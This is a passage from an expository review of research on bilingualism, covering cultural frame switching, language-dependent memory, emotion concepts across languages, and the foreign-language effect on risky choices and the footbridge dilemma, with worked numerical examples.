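In the picture experiments, a Chinese cue makes people respond in a more Chinese way on average. Benet-Martínez, Leu, Lee and Morris (2002) found that it does the opposite for some people. They measured bicultural identity integration, the degree to which a person sees their two cultures as compatible rather than opposed. Chinese Americans read a short description of someone who keeps the two cultures apart and feels caught between them, and rated how well it fit themselves. The participants then saw Chinese or American icons and explained the behaviour of the fish.

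Those who saw their cultures as compatible responded as the Hong Kong students had. Those who saw them as opposed did the reverse, explaining the fish's behaviour more by the group after seeing American icons and more by the fish's own motives after seeing Chinese ones. Maricopa Community Colleges attribute the Hong Kong students' pattern to Chinese Americans in general, but it held only for those who saw their cultures as compatible.

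One explanation is that people who feel torn between two cultures experience a cue from one of them as pressure, and resist it. A later experiment by Cheng, Lee and Benet-Martínez complicates this explanation, because the reversal depended on whether the cue was positive or negative. Participants who saw their cultures as compatible shifted towards the cued culture after positive cues and away from it after negative ones, and those who saw their cultures as opposed did the reverse. The experiments show that a cue can activate knowledge of a culture without making a person act in line with it. They also show that a group's average can hide individual responses. If half a group shifts one point towards the Chinese response and half shifts one point away, the average doesn't change, even though everyone has responded to the cue.

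Using a language can also shift people's answers away from the culture associated with it. Yang and Bond reported in 1980 that Hong Kong students gave more traditionally Chinese answers when the questionnaire was in English. They called this ethnic affirmation, because being addressed in English may have reminded the students that they were Chinese. *The impact of cultural frame switching on wellbeing*, a 2025 systematic review, notes that bicultural people differ in how they respond to the same cultural setting.

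Language does not always have an effect. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language*, asked people which of several objects belonged together. Given a monkey, a panda and a banana, someone can pair the two animals because they belong to the same category, or pair the monkey with the banana because monkeys eat bananas. Bilingual Chinese people chose more pairs like the monkey and banana than European Americans did, whichever language the test was in. Those from Mainland China and Taiwan chose more of these pairs in Chinese than in English, but language made no difference for those from Hong Kong and Singapore.

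Ji and colleagues pointed to the way people had learned English. In Hong Kong and Singapore, people usually learn it early and use it alongside Chinese, so the two languages may draw on much the same ideas. This would also explain why American icons such as Superman could affect students in Hong Kong when English did not, since English is also a local language there that people use at school and at work. The managers who gave more American answers in English don't fit this explanation, unless values are easier to shift than the way people group objects.

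Even where language had an effect, using English did not make Chinese participants respond just as Americans did. Morris, Chiu and Liu (2015), in *Polycultural Psychology*, argue that people's ties to cultures are partial and plural, and that cultures influence one another. On this view, a cue probably makes some ideas a little easier to reach while the rest of what a bicultural person knows remains in use, rather than moving the person between two complete outlooks.

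### Translations that do not match

Answers may differ between languages because people interpret the questionnaire differently in each one. The self-esteem scale that Ross and colleagues used includes the statement "I wish I could have more respect for myself", and agreement counts as a sign of low self-esteem. This item has been a problem in Chinese versions of the scale, because Chinese readers may take it as a healthy wish to become more worthy of respect. Someone with the same opinion of herself in both languages could then score lower in Chinese.

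Words for emotions raise the same difficulty. If a Chinese word for pride suggests arrogance more strongly than the English word does, a person may report less pride in Chinese while feeling exactly the same, and researchers could mistake this translation problem for a cultural difference. One precaution is to leave out words that work differently across cultures, as Şencan, Mesquita and Hoemann (2025) did in *Cultural fit in emotion versus language* when they compared Dutch-speaking Belgians with Turkish migrants in Belgium. They acknowledge that this may have led them to underestimate the real differences, since a word may mean different things in two cultures because people there feel differently.

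Şencan and colleagues also counted all the kinds of words people used when they wrote about their experiences. This measure seemed to distinguish the cultural groups more reliably than the emotion ratings did. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, students who wrote in Chinese also described themselves less favourably in their own words, and the translation of a rating scale can't explain that difference. Interviews can reveal more, as when Greek–English speakers respond to the same story in both languages, but researchers still have to compare what people say across languages.

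Translation can't explain every result. Chinese Americans who saw their cultures as compatible looked at the same pictures and did the same task as those who saw them as opposed, yet the two groups' responses shifted in opposite directions. The diary study compared participants' responses by the language they had recently been speaking, so a badly translated questionnaire is also unlikely to explain its results.

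### Habits of answering

People also differ in how they use rating scales. Some avoid the ends of a scale, and some tend to agree with whatever statement they read. These habits, called response styles, vary between countries. Students in Japan and Taiwan choose the midpoint more often than students in North America. Bilinguals may also change their response style when they switch languages. In a study of 26 countries, Harzing (2006) found that people chose middle answers more often on a questionnaire in English than on one in their native language.

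Suppose a student in Canada rates her positive mood at 6 and her negative mood at 2 on a seven-point scale in English. If she tends to answer closer to the midpoint in Chinese, she might give 5 and 3 there. The gap between the two ratings would halve, although she feels no different. Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern for mood. Harzing's finding makes this habit a less likely explanation, because it implies that the students would have given more middling answers in English, their second language. Researchers can check by including unrelated questions and seeing whether the same habit appears there.

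Cautious answering is less of a problem for the diary study. If someone moves all her ratings towards the middle by the same proportion, the correlation between positive and negative feelings stays the same. A tendency to agree is a bigger problem, because if it is stronger at some moments than at others, it raises both kinds of rating at those moments and could hide an inverse relation.

Response styles can also look like changes of personality. The textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges reports that Spanish–English bilinguals scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness when they answered in English. They may have become more outgoing, kinder and more careful in English, or they may have rated themselves more generously, since people generally like to have these traits. They may also have compared themselves with different people. Someone who compares herself with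 Americans in English and with Mexicans in Spanish can honestly rate the same behaviour differently.

### Answers for an audience

A participant who gets a questionnaire in English has some idea of who will read it. She might describe herself as independent because she thinks English-speaking researchers will expect that or understand it better, even if the way she sees herself hasn't changed.

Experiments in Hong Kong show how hard it is to separate cultural frame switching from adjusting to an audience. Bilinguals there rated themselves as more competent and conscientious in English than in Chinese. When they spoke to an interviewer, both the language and the interviewer's ethnicity affected how they rated themselves. Their behavior and observers' ratings of them also changed, so the audience influenced more than their questionnaire answers. A bicultural person may have learned, as part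 of each culture, how to present herself to its members, in which case adjusting to an audience is part of frame switching. This adjustment may also be useful to her, since *Emotional Acculturation*, by Kim and Mesquita, describes having the right emotions for a social setting as a way into a new society.

Researchers can reduce the influence of an audience by measuring things people don't easily adjust, such as literal translations like "happy nuts" and bodily responses. *Inside the kaleidoscope* (2024) describes two studies of Chinese–English bilinguals in the United States. In one, participants felt emotional expressions were stronger in Mandarin but preferred to say things like "I love you" in English, where they felt less constrained. In the other, people proficient in both languages had similar skin responses to most emotional expressions in Mandarin and English, but had larger responses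 to endearments in English.

A weaker second language can't by itself explain this, because it should have made responses to endearments smaller in English. *Inside the kaleidoscope* attributes the difference to cultural norms that encourage people in English-speaking societies to express affection more openly. The participants may also have heard and said more endearments in English, which would fit Caldwell-Harris's view that words gain emotional force from the settings where people use them. A person could acquire her emotional habits in each language this way without switching between two cultural outlooks.

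Researchers can also study gestures. *Language as a cultural trigger* (2026) examines how Bengali–English bilinguals point, which doesn't involve a translated rating scale or a midpoint to choose. Researchers who gave cultural psychology tests to GPT and ERNIE in Chinese and English could compare only written answers, so mismatched translations and answering habits matter there too.

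## Greek–English speakers responding to one story in two languages

Panayiotou (2004), in *Switching codes, switching code*, let people respond to a story in their own words instead of the fixed wording of a questionnaire. She interviewed ten professionals who were bilingual in American English and Cypriot Greek and knew both cultures well. They heard the story in English and later in Greek. It was about a young man so absorbed in his career that he neglected his girlfriend and his ailing mother. The listeners tended to be indifferent to him or disapproving in English, and more concerned about him in Greek. Panayiotou suggested that they switched social codes along with languages, meaning their expectations about how people should behave and respond to one another.

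Weaker emotional resonance in a second language might explain part of this. Someone who grew up speaking Greek could care more about the young man in Greek because Greek words move her more. But then people who grew up speaking English should have cared more about him in English. It is also hard to see why weaker feeling would turn concern into disapproval, which is itself a reaction.

The order of the two tellings is a bigger problem. Everyone heard the English version first, so they knew the plot and had had time to think about it before they heard the Greek one. Some may have decided that they had been too hard on the young man. Others may have guessed that Panayiotou was looking for a difference, or wanted to say something new. Having half the listeners start in Greek, or adding a group who heard the story twice in English, would have helped to separate the effect of language from the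 effect of repetition. With only ten people, though, each half would have had five, and one or two talkative listeners could have swayed the result.

Interviews can show what people mean by an emotion word, but they are a poor way to find out how common a reaction is. They also depend on how well bilinguals understand their own languages. In *Emotions and Multilingualism*, Pavlenko imagines a village schoolteacher who assures a visiting linguist that the emotion words of his own first language mean the same as the French ones. The teacher may be applying the categories of his first language to French, or years in France may have changed his first language. Hearing about a stranger's neglected mother is also very different from having a neglected mother oneself. According to *The bilingual emotion lexicon and emotion in vivo* (2008), most research on bilinguals' emotion words has involved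 no actual emotional experience.

### What might differ between the languages

Eleni, an invented listener, grew up in Nicosia and moved to Boston at twenty. After hearing the story in English, she says the young man needs to sort out his priorities. After hearing it in Greek, she worries that he is suffocating and will regret it when his mother dies. Her responses could differ for several reasons.

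The language Eleni is thinking in may affect which emotion concept comes to mind. Greek has the word *stenahoria*, which combines discomfort, sadness and suffocation, and she may see the young man's trouble as a case of it only when she is thinking in Greek. The story may also bring up different memories, such as her own mother's illness in Greek and a colleague who worked every weekend in English. Her sense of a fitting reaction may change too, perhaps because a decent person in Nicosia worries aloud about other people's sons, while in Boston that would be prying.

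If the concept explains why Eleni reacts differently in Greek and English, she should struggle to express her Greek reaction in English, or borrow the Greek word. If memory explains it, she should name different episodes in each language when someone asks what the story made her think of. If her sense of what is fitting explains it, she may understand both reactions in both languages and still find one out of place.

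A language-indexed emotion repertoire can include all of these. "Indexed" here loosely means that a language makes some parts of the repertoire easier to reach, as a book's index makes some pages quicker to find. A speaker can still reach those parts in other ways. Eleni can have such a repertoire without having a second set of emotions or feeling more strongly in Greek.

### Concepts that are shared, separate or changed

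Panayiotou discussed *stenahoria* in a companion paper, *Bilingual emotions*, which also drew on interviews with Greek–English speakers. She argued that neither *stenahoria* nor the English "frustration" has a direct translation in the other language. But she concluded that they may be cultural translations of each other, based on how bilinguals described the two words and used them in context. If so, a Greek speaker and an English speaker could use them in similar circumstances to describe different feelings.

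Many emotion words cause no such trouble. Pavlenko (2009), in *Conceptual Representation in the Bilingual Lexicon and Second Language Vocabulary Learning*, sorts pairs of words by how much their concepts overlap. Russian and English speakers describing a woman in a short film used *rasstroennaia* and "upset" for the same situation. Americans learning Russian picked up the Russian word easily because they only had to attach it to a concept they already had.

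An English speaker can be jealous of a partner's ex or of a friend's trip to Hawaii. Russian uses *revnost'* for the first feeling and *zavist'*, or envy, for the second. Stepanova Sachs and Coley gave short descriptions of situations like these to Russian speakers, English speakers, and Russian–English bilinguals who had learned English as teenagers or adults. When the bilinguals named the emotions, they followed the rules of the language they were using. In Russian they kept the two words separate, but in English they accepted both "envy" and "jealousy" for the envy stories.

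The researchers also showed people three situations at a time and asked which two belonged together. When the three were an envy story, a jealousy story and an unrelated one, people who spoke only Russian treated them all as different. The bilinguals grouped envy with jealousy, as English speakers did. Although they still used the Russian words correctly, English seems to have weakened their distinction between the two concepts. A study of their word choice alone would have suggested that they kept the two languages' emotion concepts separate.

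The Russian verb *perezhivat'*, which means roughly to suffer, worry or experience things keenly, has no English counterpart. Native speakers in Russia regularly used it to describe the main characters of two films. American learners of Russian did not use it, and some told Pavlenko and Driagina that they had studied the word but still weren't sure when it applied. Russian–English bilinguals living in the United States did not use it either, though they had presumably grown up with it. Learning a second language may have made the concept less available to them, but people who emigrate may also differ in other ways from those who stay.

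Bilinguals also carry concepts from one language into the other. Some of the American learners said in Russian that something was "frustrating" the woman in the film, using a Russianised form of the English verb. Bilinguals who had lived in the United States said in Russian that a man in a film was invading a woman's "solitude", which they used in place of "privacy". Pavlenko notes that Greek–English speakers borrow emotion words from their second language in the same way.

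Pavlenko therefore proposes a model in which some of a bilingual's concepts are shared by both languages, some overlap in part and some belong to one language only. As people learn and use a second language, they may change the boundaries of their existing concepts, develop new ones, or merge two into one that matches neither language. The model allows for two entirely separate sets of concepts, but only if the languages share almost no concepts and neither set influences the other. The evidence from Russian and English goes against both conditions.

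Concepts of common emotions may be about equally available in both of a bilingual's languages. In *How first- and second-language emotion words influence emotion perception in Swedish–English bilinguals*, Champoux-Larsson and Nook (2024) showed 140 people a face expressing anger, disgust or sadness, followed by another face or by an emotion word in Swedish or English. Participants had one second to decide whether the two matched. They were faster and more accurate with words than with a second face, but their performance did not differ significantly between Swedish and English words. If they had to translate "sadness" into *sorg* before reaching the concept, they should have been slower with English words.

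This result counts against the idea that second-language words feel weaker because they have weaker links to emotion concepts, at least among people who speak the second language well. We can learn little from it about words like *stenahoria*, because the researchers used three emotions with easy translations, which every participant knew. The researchers also gave all the instructions in English, which may have made the English words a little easier to use.

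### Memories that come back in one language

*Language-Dependent Memory* (Marian, 1999) mentions a woman who had lived in the United States for more than a decade. When someone asked her in her native language for her apartment number, she gave the number of her old flat in her native country. She explained that it had popped into her head because of the way the question was asked. Language-dependent memory is the tendency to recall an event more easily in the language that was in use when it happened. More generally, people remember better when the circumstances of recall resemble those of the original experience.

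Marian and Neisser (2000), in *Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories*, tested this with Russian–English speakers in two experiments. Marian's earlier conference paper gives the details of what appear to be the same experiments. The first involved 20 Cornell University students who had moved to the United States at 14 on average and were about 22 at the time. Each had one interview in Russian and one in English, with half starting in each language. In each interview, they heard eight words, such as "summer", "doctor" or "bride", and told a story from their own lives that each word brought to mind. Marian told them she was comparing storytelling styles in different languages, and none guessed that the experiment was about memory.

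Afterwards the students said which language they had been speaking or hearing when each event happened. In the Russian interview they recalled an average of 5.15 events from Russian-speaking times, compared with 2.85 in the English interview. For events from English-speaking times, the averages were 1.3 in the Russian interview and 3.35 in the English one. The interview language made no reliable difference to how many events they recalled from times when they had used both languages. The order of the interviews had no significant effect. Panayiotou's design could not test for an order effect.

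The cue words alone might have caused all of this. Someone who hears the Russian word for "bride" may think of a wedding where people were using that word. So in the second experiment, with 24 students, half the cue words in each interview were in the other language. A student interviewed in Russian might hear "bride" in English and then tell the story in Russian. Each student gave four memories for each of the four combinations of interview language and cue language, so every row below adds up to 96.

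| Interview language | Cue word language | Russian-speaking times | English-speaking times | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Russian | 75 | 10 | 11 |
| Russian | English | 66 | 17 | 13 |
| English | Russian | 59 | 27 | 10 |
| English | English | 48 | 37 | 11 |

The language of the interview and the language of the cue word both affected what people remembered, and their effects added up. The interview language had the larger effect, significantly so for memories from English-speaking times. A single word can evidently bring back a scene, but speaking a language for a while also seems to put people in a frame of mind that makes other events experienced in that language easier to recall.

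Even so, the last row contains more memories from Russian-speaking times than from English-speaking ones. The students had spent most of their lives speaking Russian, and they could recall those years in English without any Russian prompts. Language changed how likely they were to recall an event, but that likelihood was never close to zero.

The effect may also depend on having used each language in a separate part of life. Schrauf and Rubin did not find that older Spanish–English speakers recalled events from earlier in life when using Spanish than when using English. They had emigrated at about 28 and were about 65 at the time of the study, so they had used both languages for nearly four decades. Marian points out that it would then be hard to tell from an event's date which language it happened in. However, Schrauf and Rubin later concluded in *Internal languages of retrieval* (2000)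 that bilinguals store and retrieve certain memories in one language or the other, and that this stays stable over time.

Memory could explain Panayiotou's result fairly simply. If hearing the story in Greek reminds a listener of more of the years she spent speaking Greek, and those years were full of parents, cousins and neighbours, she may worry more about a neglected mother. This could happen even if her emotion concepts and her view of right behaviour were the same in both languages. An interviewer could test this by asking listeners after each telling whom the young man reminded them of.

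### Reactions that seem fitting

In *‘Stop Doing That, Ia Komu Skazala!’*, Pavlenko (2004) distinguishes the means a language offers for expressing emotion from a community's standards for judging emotional behaviour. The means include words, diminutives and noises, such as a French [bz] of irritation. She illustrates the standards with Howard Dean, who ended a speech in Iowa with a high-pitched scream while seeking the Democratic nomination for US president in 2004. Journalists replayed the scream for days without explaining what was wrong with it, because they assumed their audience already knew. Pavlenko remarks that shrill speeches from political leaders were normal in other times and places.

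A bilingual who has learned two sets of standards may express a feeling more strongly in one language without feeling it more strongly. *Getting 'emotional' in two languages* (2004) examines how one French–Portuguese speaker, Linda, told stories about her life. Listeners found her more forceful in French and thought she seemed like a different kind of person. The paper attributes this to the personas available to her in each language rather than to the structure of French or Portuguese. One speaker is enough to show that such a difference exists, but not whether it comes from the languages or from the particular people she has spoken them with.

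*Self-construal and emotion in bicultural bilinguals* (Marian and Kaushanskaya, 2004) helps to separate the effects of memory from these habits of self-presentation. It analyses personal memories that Russian–English speakers told in both languages. The speakers expressed more intense emotion when they told a story in the language they had been using when the event happened. But they described themselves more as individuals in English and more as members of a group in Russian, whichever language they had been using at the time of the event. Language-dependent memory can't easily explain this shift in self-description, since it also appeared in English stories about events from Russian-speaking times.

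## Risky choices and the footbridge dilemma in a foreign language

Bilinguals may react differently in their two languages because they associate each with particular people, places and ideas. But if a foreign language changes people's choices just by being foreign, those associations shouldn't matter.

### The disease problem

Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012), in *The Foreign-Language Effect*, used a well-known problem about risk to test whether people choose differently in a foreign language. A disease will kill 600,000 people unless they get medicine. Medicine A will save 200,000 of them. Medicine B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600,000 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Both medicines save 200,000 people on average, but B is riskier.

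Other participants read a version about deaths. With A, 400,000 people will die. With B, there is a one-in-three chance that no one will die and a two-in-three chance that 600,000 will. The outcomes are the same as before, but people tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

American students who read the problem in English showed the usual effect, with 77% choosing the safe medicine in the version about lives saved and 47% in the version about deaths. The wording made no appreciable difference to similar students who read it in Japanese, which they had begun learning at about 17. Keysar and colleagues found the same pattern in Korean students using English and in English speakers in Paris using French, who read a version about saving jobs.

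Students who ignored the foreign text and guessed would also have chosen the safe option equally often in both versions. To check for this, the researchers gave 84 English speakers the jobs problem in Spanish. Similar shares again chose the safe option in the usual two versions (75% and 71%). In a third version, the safe option saved only 1,000 jobs, while the gamble had a two-in-three chance of saving all 600,000. Only 14% chose the safe option in that version, so most participants must have read the numbers.

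About 30 people read each version in Japanese, so the experiment could have missed a modest framing effect. A combined analysis of the three experiments is more convincing, since it found that wording mattered reliably less in the foreign language. But the disease problem has no correct answer, so the students using Japanese, though more consistent as a group, did not necessarily choose a better medicine.

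### Bets and auctions

Many people turn down a bet with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, because they mind losing more than they enjoy winning. Keysar and colleagues offered Korean students 18 hypothetical bets in which the possible gain exceeded the possible loss. The students accepted 67% of the bets in English and 57% in Korean, and the acceptance rates differed only when the stakes were large. In another experiment, English speakers in Chicago received $15 and could bet it one dollar at a time on coin tosses, getting back $2.50 for each correct call. They bet 71% of the time in Spanish and 54% in English.

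Every bet in both experiments favoured the participant on average, so accepting the bets was sensible. But because there were no unfavourable bets, we can't tell whether a foreign language helped people weigh the odds or just made them more willing to gamble.

Fu, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language on Decision-Making*, used an auction in which bidding too eagerly can lose money. The 350 participants, all Mandarin-speaking students in Beijing, took part entirely in Chinese or entirely in English. In groups of 6 or 12, they bid for a jar of 200 coins, some worth one yuan and the rest a tenth of a yuan. Each bidder first saw a private random sample of ten coins. The highest bidder won the jar but paid the second-highest bid.

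Suppose half the coins are worth one yuan, which makes the jar worth 110 yuan. By luck, two of the twelve bidders each see seven one-yuan coins in their samples, so they estimate that the jar is worth about 140 yuan. If both bid 140, one of them wins the jar and loses 30 yuan. Economists call this the winner's curse. A careful bidder offers less than her sample suggests, because she is most likely to win when her sample was misleadingly good.

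In the first auction, students using Chinese bid an average of 16 yuan above the best bid in theory, while students using English bid only about 1 yuan above it. Among the winners, 95% of those using Chinese paid more than the jar was worth, compared with 68% of those using English. (BFI's research brief on the experiment, *The Impact of Language on Decision-Making* (2025), mistakenly gives these as percentages of all bidders.) There were only about 20 first auctions in each language, and the winners' profits did not differ reliably between the two. The difference in bids is firmer evidence because it draws on every student.

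The difference disappeared in the next nine auctions, where 84% of winners using Chinese and 85% of winners using English overpaid. Everyone saw the two highest bids after each auction, and this feedback closed the gap by making the English group do worse. Those students apparently concluded that they would have to bid more to win. Fu and colleagues found that bidders became less careful after a winner had overpaid.

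The students using English also took about ten seconds longer to bid in the first auction. Fu and colleagues link this to more careful thought, but people also read more slowly in a foreign language. The researchers acknowledge that, because all the students were Mandarin speakers, English may have affected them through ideas they associate with it.

The auction result is a little surprising, since estimating the value of a jar of coins isn't a very emotional task. But a foreign language evidently doesn't protect people from bias in general. In six studies, Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018), in *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, found no evidence that it reduced two biases that don't arise from emotion: judging a decision by how it happened to turn out, and judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. Adding emotional content to the problems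 made no difference.

### The footbridge dilemma

In the footbridge dilemma, five people will die under a runaway train unless you push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people refuse to push him. A utilitarian judges an action by its consequences, which here favour pushing, while a deontologist judges it by moral rules, such as the rule against killing.

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, first gave the dilemma to 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel. When they read it in their native language, 20% would push the man, compared with 33% when they read it in a foreign language. The Israeli group had only 18 people, and its figures were 10% and 75%. Without that group, the overall figures were 21% and 31%.

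A second experiment, with 725 participants, found a larger shift, from 18% to 44%. The participants also considered the switch dilemma, in which pulling a lever diverts the train from five people to one. Language made no difference to their answers, with 81% saying they would pull the lever in their native language and 80% in a foreign one.

The switch dilemma helps to rule out guessing. Random answers pull any percentage towards 50%, so for guessing alone to raise the percentage who would push the man from 18% to 44%, about four in five participants would have had to answer at random. That would also have lowered the percentage who would pull the lever from 81% to about 56%, but that percentage didn't change. The switch dilemma is weaker evidence that a foreign language matters only when a dilemma is upsetting, because so many people were already willing to pull the lever that the percentage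 had little room to rise.

In the second experiment, Costa and colleagues assigned languages to whole classrooms of 10 to 50 students, so anything classmates had in common could have affected one language condition more than the other. In the first experiment, they assigned languages to individuals, which avoids this problem, and the shift was about half as large.

### Why researchers cross the languages

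The second experiment included native English speakers who had learned Spanish and native Spanish speakers who had learned English. The table gives the percentage of each group who would push the man.

| Native language | Answering in English | Answering in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| English | 18% | 40% |
| Spanish | 47% | 19% |

The English speakers were more willing to push the man in Spanish than in English, but the Spanish speakers were far less willing. If Spanish had its effect by reminding people of a more collectivist culture, where the good of the group comes first, it should have made both groups more willing to push. Costa and colleagues might have settled on that explanation if they had tested only the English speakers.

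We can estimate the two influences separately. Suppose using a foreign language adds *F* percentage points, and using Spanish, with whatever culture it brings to mind, adds *S*. English speakers who change to Spanish get both, so *F* + *S* = 22. Spanish speakers who change to English gain *F* and lose *S*, so *F* − *S* = 28. *F* is therefore 25 and *S* is −3. This assumes that using a foreign language affects both groups equally, but *S* would still be small if the effects differed somewhat.

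Many experiments lack this check. For example, the review chapter *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes a study in Hong Kong where people were more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine, and trusted the information more, after reading about it in English than in Chinese. This may reflect whom they expect to publish health information in each language more than the fact that English is foreign to them.

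Someone who reads a dilemma in a foreign language may imagine that it happens abroad, to foreigners, and care less about the man on the bridge. Crossing the languages can't rule this out, because it would affect both groups in the same way. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) raise this possibility in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, but point to a study of other moral judgments in which the effect remained when researchers told participants to assume that the people involved were from their own country.

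### How large the effect is

Circi and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, combined the results of 47 experiments, 38 on moral choices and 9 on risk, and found an effect in both areas. Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021), in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*, report that the average effect on moral choices was 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.30). By a standard conversion, this effect would raise the percentage of people willing to push the man from 20% to about 27%. The shift in Costa and colleagues' second experiment was about three times as large on the same scale.

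The effect was larger (0.30) when the two languages were dissimilar, as English and Spanish are in Circi and colleagues' classification, and close to zero (0.06) when they were similar, like English and German. Proficiency in the foreign language made no difference. But *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational* (Dias Costa, 2026) reports that a meta-analysis by Stankovic and colleagues (2022) found that the effect weakened as reading proficiency rose, and that it was robust in dilemmas like the footbridge, where someone must harm another person directly. Another meta-analysis, of 15 articles on risky and moral choices, found a reliable effect that didn't depend on proficiency, the age at which people learned the language, or the type of problem.

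The meta-analyses may disagree about proficiency partly because most studies rely on self-ratings, and the scales differ between studies. In Costa and colleagues' second experiment, using a foreign language raised willingness to push the man by 32 percentage points among people who rated their proficiency below average and by 20 points among the rest.

These averages may also be too high, because the meta-analysis of 15 articles left out unpublished work, which is more likely to have found no effect. Preregistered studies are less prone to this bias.

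Nadarevic and colleagues preregistered two experiments with German speakers who had learned English, and found no overall effect of language in either. In the first, 64 people each judged 32 dilemmas. Only 4% approved of pushing the man in English, compared with 17% in German. This difference was the opposite of the usual pattern, but it was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 505 participants judged four dilemmas each, but only 124 read the standard versions, where breaking a rule produces the better outcome. Among those 124, approval of pushing the man was 24% in English and 19% in German. A dilemma about torturing a kidnapper to find missing children showed an effect (72% against 54%) that only just reached statistical significance.

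The second experiment was likely to detect an overall effect only if that effect was somewhat larger than Circi and colleagues' average. The results are therefore evidence against a shift as large as Costa and colleagues found, but not against a small one. They also fit the finding that the effect nearly disappears between similar languages. However, Geipel and colleagues tested German speakers in English too, and those participants found pushing the man more permissible in English than in German.

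Nadarevic and colleagues suggest that the number of dilemmas may matter, since people may feel little in either language by the twentieth one. In an earlier study, Chinese speakers judged 39 dilemmas and showed no general effect of using English, even though the two languages are very different. They did show an effect for the footbridge dilemma.

The influence of similarity is also hard to separate from how people learned a language and how well they know it. In a study by Dylman and Champoux-Larsson, Swedish speakers showed the effect in French but not in English or Norwegian. French is less like Swedish than the other two, but the participants also understood it less well, and Swedes hear a great deal of English in songs and on television.

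### Less emotion, more thought or weaker rules

Keysar et al. and Costa et al. favour an explanation based on emotion. Pushing a man to his death is horrifying, but the pupil and skin measurements suggest that foreign words arouse people less. If people feel less horror in a foreign language, more of them would choose to save the five.

Geipel and colleagues tested this with 152 Chinese students, who read the dilemmas in Chinese or English and then rated how upset, worried and sad they felt. About 10% of those who read in Chinese thought it permissible to push the man, compared with 22% of those who read in English. Average distress was also lower in English, at 4.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.4 in Chinese. Both results fit the explanation, but distress was lower by a similar amount for the switch dilemma, where the language didn't change people's judgments.

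The researchers also tested whether distress explained the shift in the footbridge dilemma. If it did, adjusting for each person's distress should shrink the difference between the languages. On a seven-point scale of permissibility, the difference was 1.41 points before the adjustment and 1.40 after. The 95% confidence interval for the part that distress could explain ran from −0.085 to 0.109, so distress explained very little at most.

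Participants rated their distress only after judging the dilemma, and such ratings can miss differences that show up in pupil responses, so emotion may still play some part. But *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* notes that other studies have also usually found no link between lower arousal and changed decisions. One study found that people who used fewer emotional words in a foreign language made more outcome-based choices, though critics objected that word choice is only an indirect measure of feeling.

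A foreign language might instead make people think harder, because they have to read slowly. Costa and colleagues' second experiment offers some support for this. Some participants were also given three short logic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and 60% of those using a foreign language solved at least one, compared with 47% of those using their native language. But Dias Costa reports that later research on reasoning and response times has generally not found that people think harder in a foreign language. Vives and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well either, since harder thinking should also have reduced the biases they tested.

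Geipel and colleagues propose that social and moral rules are harder to recall in a foreign language. Children learn rules such as "don't push people" and "don't keep what isn't yours" in their first language, often from an adult scolding them. Marian and Neisser found that people recall memories more easily in the language of the original experience, so a foreign language may bring back fewer of these lessons. Few people learn a rule about railway switches as children, which could explain why language doesn't affect their answers to the switch dilemma.

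To compare the rule-based explanation with the emotional one, Geipel and colleagues added two dilemmas. In one, someone in need finds a rich person's wallet and must decide whether to keep the money. Keeping it breaks a rule but isn't very upsetting. In the other, villagers are hiding from soldiers, and a parent must smother a crying baby or everyone will die. They found a foreign-language effect in the wallet dilemma but not in the crying baby dilemma, which seems to favour the rule-based explanation.

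On a seven-point scale, participants rated keeping the money 0.52 points more permissible in English, and smothering the baby 0.45 points more permissible. With about 70 participants, only the first difference was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, so they are weak evidence that English affects the two judgments differently.

Other evidence about rules is mixed. The review chapter describes research in which people using a foreign language were more accepting of harmful lies and less accepting of kind ones, as we would expect if rules about both had weakened. But weaker rules should also make people cheat more. In some experiments, people rolled a die in private and earned more money for reporting a higher number. One set of these experiments found less cheating in a foreign language, and another found no consistent difference.

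### Separating rules from outcomes

Someone who would push the man off the footbridge may care more than others about saving five people, or less about killing one. Their answer to the standard dilemma doesn't show which, because saving the five requires breaking the rule against killing. The same problem arises when researchers give such dilemmas to language models.

*Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral* (Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues, 2025) uses invented numbers to show how caring less about both the rule against pushing the man and saving five people could look like a utilitarian shift. In its example, the rule has a strength of 10 and the wish to save the five has a strength of 8. If a foreign language weakens each by a quarter, they fall to 7.5 and 6. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.5, so more people choose to push the man, even though they care less about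 saving the five. In the switch dilemma, both might start at 8 and fall to 6, which leaves the balance unchanged.

This example assumes people respond to the gap between the two strengths. If they respond to the ratio, nothing changes, since 10 to 8 is the same ratio as 7.5 to 6. Process dissociation, a method Conway and Gawronski developed for moral dilemmas, makes the idea more precise. Participants judge the standard dilemma and a version in which killing the man would save only one person. In that version, both the rule and the outcome count against pushing him.

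The method assumes that a person decides by the outcome with probability *U*. If she doesn't, she follows the rule with probability *D*. If she does neither, she accepts the action. She therefore rejects pushing the man to save five with probability (1 − *U*) × *D*, and rejects pushing him to save one with probability *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives *U*, and dividing the first by 1 − *U* gives *D*.

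In this invented example, a foreign language reduces both *U* and *D* by a quarter.

| | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based inclination (*U*) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Rule-based inclination (*D*) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Would push the man to save five | 36% | 49% |
| Would push the man to save one | 16% | 34% |

In the last row, people have also become more willing to kill for no overall benefit, so a researcher who used only the standard dilemma would be wrong to call the rise from 36% to 49% utilitarian. The same reduction has little effect if the rule is already weak, as it may be in the switch dilemma. With *U* and *D* both at 0.20, it raises acceptance only from 84% to 87%.

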